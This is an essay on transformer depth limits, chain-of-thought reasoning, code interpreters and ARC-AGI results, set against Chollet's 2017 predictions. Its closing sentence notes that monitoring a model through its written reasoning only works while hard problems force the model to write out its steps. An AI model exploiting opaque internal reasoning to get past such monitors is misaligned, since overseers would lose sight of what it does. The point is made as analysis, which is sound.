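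In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) used a few solved examples of each task to choose a program. They searched for the program that gave the correct answers to those examples the highest probability, then used it on new questions. On questions from 49 school and university subjects, the chosen programs averaged 63.7% across seven models, compared with 66.0% for the standard order. Using the program only when it made the model sufficiently more confident in its answer raised the average to 67.4%. When they retrained Li and colleagues' predictor on the same examples, it learned to keep the standard order and also scored 66.0%.

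The method worked much better on the first version of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, at least for one weak model with seven billion weights. The puzzles were multiple-choice, and an answer counted only if the model chose it in all three orderings of the options. With two or three examples per puzzle, the chosen programs raised accuracy from 27.1% to 42.9%, and a vote among 15 programs reached 54.0%. But simply repeating layers 15 to 18 on every puzzle reached 44.6%, so choosing a single program for each puzzle did no better than using the same change for all of them. For Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, the chosen programs lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 69.9%.

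The same study shows how much a search can overstate a model's ability. The search appeared to repair 82 of the 181 puzzles that the weak model had failed, but only 38 of these repairs still worked after Štefánik and colleagues reordered the answer options.

Choosing a program for each task can help when the examples are informative enough. On 113 varied language tasks with ten examples each, the weak model scored 42.5% in the standard order, 45.6% with the best single program and 51.8% with a program chosen for each task. With programs chosen for different tasks, the score fell back to 42.5%, so the gain depended on matching the program to the task.

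On grade-school maths problems, however, choosing programs by their examples did worse than the standard order. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 95 raised the chance that one of them was right, but lowered the accuracy of the one selected. Štefánik and colleagues also trained a network to write programs, using up to 106,000 successful steps from searches on 7,473 problems. The network never beat the standard order and ended up producing the same program for every problem.

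## Writing steps out as text and code

A language model can repeat an operation without any change to its layers, because it runs a new forward pass for every token it writes. The token chosen at the top of the stack enters layer 1 in the next pass, so a late result can reach the early layers. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

The model that stores the performer of "Imagine" in layer 20 and Lennon's marriage in layer 8 can't get from the song to Ono in one pass. But if it first writes "The performer is John Lennon", using the name from layer 20, later passes have "Lennon" in their input and layer 8 can retrieve Ono. Writing the same sentence would also work if the two facts were swapped between the layers, so it no longer matters where training put them.

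The five-cup task also becomes a series of small steps if the model writes the new order after each swap:

```
start            A B C D E
swap 1 and 3     C B A D E
swap 2 and 3     C A B D E
swap 1 and 5     E A B D C
```

Each line depends only on the line above and one instruction, so a pass has to work out at most one swap, whether the list has three instructions or 3,000. The model still has to find the right instruction, which may get harder as the list grows.

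Written steps can replace the open-ended loop of the halve-or-triple program. Starting from 6, the model writes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and then stops. Every pass uses the same weights, results from late layers reach early layers on the next pass, and the number of passes depends on the input. The order of computation within a pass is still fixed, so each step must be small enough for one pass.

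A token carries far less information than a vector, but it is exact. Even if the top-layer vector mixes several candidate tokens, the next pass receives the vector of only one. However, a wrong token also stays in the text, and later steps may build on it.

### What the number of steps allows

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results on how the power of a transformer grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. With numbers of about log n bits, they are:

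| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every problem solvable in linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The second and third rows assume average hard attention. One half of the polynomial result holds because a computer can carry out each forward pass in polynomial time, so it can also carry out polynomially many of them in polynomial time. Theorists prove the other half by showing that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine.

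A Turing machine has a long tape of cells with one symbol each, a head that is over one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. At every step, a table of rules looks at the state and the symbol under the head. It gives a symbol to write, a new state and a direction in which to move. The transformer writes one token per step, which records these three results. It doesn't keep a copy of the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the head from its own earlier tokens:

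| Step | Head at cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | b | right |
| 2 | 1 | c | right |
| 3 | 2 | b | left |
| 4 | ? | | |

Attention first adds up the moves, two to the right and one to the left, which put the head at cell 1. It then finds the most recent step when the head was at that cell, step 2, and reads the symbol written then, c. If the head had never visited the cell, the symbol would come from the input. The latest token contains the current state, so the per-token network can look up the rule and produce the next token.

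These results also show when a short chain of thought is not enough. A problem that needs cubic time can't be solved with a number of steps proportional to n. Working out who can force a win in chess on an n × n board, with no limit on the length of a game, provably takes exponential time, so no chain of polynomial length can do it for every position. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that parity requires a number of steps proportional to n under unique hard attention. With softmax attention, Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer computes parity in a single pass, with no chain of thought.

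Many of these constructions use attention or numerical precision that real models don't have. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a more realistic construction with softmax attention and rounded numbers. The transformer needs depth and width proportional to log t to imitate a Turing machine for up to t steps, so doubling the time limit adds only a constant number of layers. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

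They also analysed a variant in which the model occasionally writes a summary, discards the rest of its working and continues from the summary alone. The size of the model then depends on how much memory the calculation uses rather than how long it runs. The model can therefore be much smaller for a calculation like the halve-or-triple program, which may run for thousands of steps but only has to remember the current number and the count.

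To test this, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. With summaries, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working in the text failed once the text passed a certain length. Larger models handled longer texts, which is consistent with the theory. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and Brösamle and Eckstein note that some tasks the theorems cover are hard to learn in practice.

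### When written steps help

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares direct answers with written reasoning in three open models. Each cell in the table gives the figure for direct answers first, then the figure for written reasoning. GSM8K and MATH contain maths problems, MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and is unrelated to ARC-AGI, and HumanEval tests the ability to write short Python functions.

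| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |
| HumanEval | 74.4% → 45.7% | 51.8% → 61.0% | 62.2% → 85.4% |

Written steps helped a great deal in maths and hardly at all on questions that mostly require recall. Sprague and colleagues, whom Kurtulush cites, found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers. On MMLU, 95% of the benefit came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the answer.

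In the tests, direct answers became less accurate as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written reasoning stayed roughly level. Kurtulush sees this as a sign that the problems strain the capacity of a single pass. That may be so, but the fixed number of layers is unlikely to be the whole reason, because GSM8K problems take two to eight steps and the smallest model has 28 layers. It may not have learned in training to do these steps without writing them out, as with the chains of references that Jin and colleagues studied.

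The only large loss was in programming, where written reasoning lowered the smallest model's score by 28.7 points. When answering directly, the models could write up to 256 tokens of code, so they were already putting intermediate results into text. Kurtulush scored the longest block of code in each response, so a small model that splits its code across an explanation could lose points without reasoning any worse.

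Longer chains also leave more room for the compounding errors that Dziri and colleagues described. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues) varied the number of required steps N from 5 to 50 and kept everything else the same. It fitted the results with p^N, where p is the chance of getting one step right. On two tasks, tracking positions in a grid and following chains of aliases, p was above 92% for the leading models. On the hardest task, which involved chains of social relations, it was above 86% for Claude. If p is 92%, accuracy after 50 steps is only 1.5%.

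Making the models write down the state after every step did not help on the most complex problems. But that comparison used only 20 problems, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known experiment on long written reasoning is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of N discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never places a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.

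On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had tokens left. Including the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Anthropic's model Claude Opus as co-author. It objects that the full list of moves for a large tower is longer than the permitted output. It also points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. The Apple test counted these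 cases as failures. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but the point about impossible puzzles is correct.

Neither objection accounts for all the failures. Solving the puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even though it could write 64,000 tokens. It also failed on the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests and found failures at around eight discs, but models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

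Compounding errors can explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, even if the model's ability doesn't suddenly drop. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right completes 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time.

To address these errors, Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The system called a small language model separately for each move, with only the strategy, the current position and the previous move in the prompt. It sampled several answers and accepted the first move to get k votes ahead of any other.

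If the right move gets each vote with probability p and all other votes go to the same wrong move, the chance of accepting the wrong one is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For p = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves, and a lead of four gives about one per 100 million. A model can therefore write out a very long series of steps if something corrects errors along the way. But the researchers supplied the strategy and split up the task, so the model didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

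### Letting an interpreter run the steps

A model can also write a program and leave the steps to an interpreter, the software that runs code. This program solves the Tower of Hanoi:

```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

A five-line recursive program can solve the Tower of Hanoi. To move n discs, it moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disc and then puts the others back on top. The same program produces 7 moves for three discs and 1,048,575 for 20. In Lawsen's reply, several models wrote a correct program for 15 discs in fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would take over 300,000.

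The interpreter provides what the stack of layers lacks. It keeps variables in the computer's memory, where a value stays exact until the program changes it. It runs only the chosen branch and repeats a loop until a condition holds. None of this passes through the model's vectors. The model only has to write the program correctly, so its errors build up with the length of the program rather than the number of steps the program runs.

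The interpreter then returns its output as text. If the program crashes or gives a wrong result on a known example, the model can read that output and write a better version. But running code doesn't help the model decide what the program should do, and some tasks are hard to state as exact rules. For example, nobody knows how to write rules by hand for recognizing a cat in a photograph, and networks work best on this kind of problem.

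### Three ways of solving ARC-AGI

Researchers can use Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles to compare direct answers, written reasoning and programs. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

On the first version of ARC-AGI, Astra scored 92% without written reasoning, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. These scores still don't quite measure what a model can do in a single pass, because the answer to a puzzle is normally a whole grid, and a model that writes the grid cell by cell can read the cells it has already filled in.

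On the harder second version, systems that search for programs come close to GPT-6.2's 95.8% with much smaller models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running an open model on four graphics cards without internet access. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that transform grids, and a further stage checks their solutions and revises the answers. A program that fails on one of the example pairs must be wrong, so the system can reject it without knowing the answer to the puzzle. The layer searches in the previous section had no such check and relied on the known answer.

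Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. That result is for a fully private set of puzzles. Commercial models are tested on a different set, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that those puzzles carry some risk of leaking because they pass through the companies' servers.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions, but no rules and no goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. The table shows how much the results since then depend on the set-up:

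| System | What it keeps from move to move | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Notes | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.5 | A Python model of the game | Public | 58.12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Notes | Public | 13.33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A program of the game's rules | Public | 95.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its earlier reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Notes | Semi-private | 81.2% |
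| GPT-6.2 Astra | Notes | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Its earlier reasoning | Semi-private | 100% |

The low score for GPT-5.5 comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A common failure there was to learn correctly what an action did but misunderstand the game as a whole. Writing its model of the game as a program makes such mistakes easier for a system to notice, because it can run the program and compare the predictions with what happened. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against all earlier observations, simplified it and used it to plan. The system completely solved 15 of the 25 public games. The two GPT-5.5 scores are for different games, so the difference can't be credited to the programs alone.

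Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights, also by having it write each game's rules as a program. But they replayed low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Better memory may also account for part of the gain. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examined whether agents need such programs, but all four versions it tested could use Python, so it can't show what code adds over text.

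Astra's results suggest that a strong model no longer needs to run code for these games. It reached 99.9% without a place to run code, which ARC Prize provided only in a separate test. Access to its earlier reasoning mattered more than how much it reasoned before each move. With that access, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off. When it could keep only notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

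The notes look a lot like code. In one game, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to coloured parts. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added one program for combat and another for moving guards, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with the game.

### Chollet's predictions in 2026

In a 2017 post on the Keras blog, Chollet wrote that programming, the scientific method, long-term planning and "algorithmic-like data manipulation" were out of reach for deep learning, no matter how much data a model had. His leading example was writing software from a product description, which current models do routinely.

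This prediction has to cover networks that write step by step, because recurrent networks were already translating sentences one word at a time by 2017, and nobody would have expected a network to output an entire codebase in one pass. Networks that write step by step now do the task, so restricting the claim to a single forward pass doesn't make the prediction correct.

Chollet also said that training a network even to sort was tremendously difficult. Zhou and colleagues later found that small transformers learn to sort lists longer than those in training, but without a sorting program's guarantee of a correct result. A language model with a Python interpreter gets that guarantee by writing one line of code.

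Mathematics provides the longest chains of reasoning. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any that don't follow, so a mistake can't spread unnoticed through the rest of the proof, as it can in an ordinary chain of thought.

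Chollet also argued on the Keras blog that deep networks only generalise locally, to situations very close to their training data. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people work out the physics and need only a few. ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar, since the games are unfamiliar and every action counts. With its earlier reasoning available, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels it completed. The games are small and follow fixed rules, so they are much simpler than landing a rocket, but Astra's performance on them is not local generalisation in Chollet's sense.

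His prediction of what would replace pure deep learning was much closer to what happened. In the companion essay on the Keras blog, he predicted systems that combine learned modules for intuition with algorithmic modules for reasoning, and thought that automatic program writing might be about to take off. A language model with an interpreter fits this description well. The main difference is that the same learned network both recognises the pattern and writes the algorithm.

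On one reading of this record, Chollet's central argument still stands, because it concerns a chain of layers that runs once. A single pass still has a fixed number of steps, and models still do far worse on long calculations when they answer directly than when they write out the steps, as GPT-5's multiplication scores showed. Models overcame the limit only by using text, code or a proof checker outside the chain.

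On the other reading, the limit no longer matters because people use the whole system, not a single pass. With enough written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can, and a code interpreter can do long computations efficiently and exactly. The fixed order then mostly affects how much computation a task takes. For example, GPT-5 needed thousands of tokens for a multiplication that a pocket calculator does instantly.

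Each reading is true of what it describes, but the second fits Chollet's predictions better because they were about tasks. He underestimated what a loop adds. He considered recurrent networks only slightly less limited than other networks, because an engineer had written their loop. An engineer also wrote the loop that feeds each token back into a language model, but the model's output determines each new token and when the loop stops. This lets the same fixed layers solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, instead of only those in TC0.

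The single-pass limit still matters when a model can't write out its steps, as in a system that must react within milliseconds and has no time to generate thousands of tokens. It also matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because a low opaque serial depth helps them only as long as the model has to write out its steps to solve hard problems.
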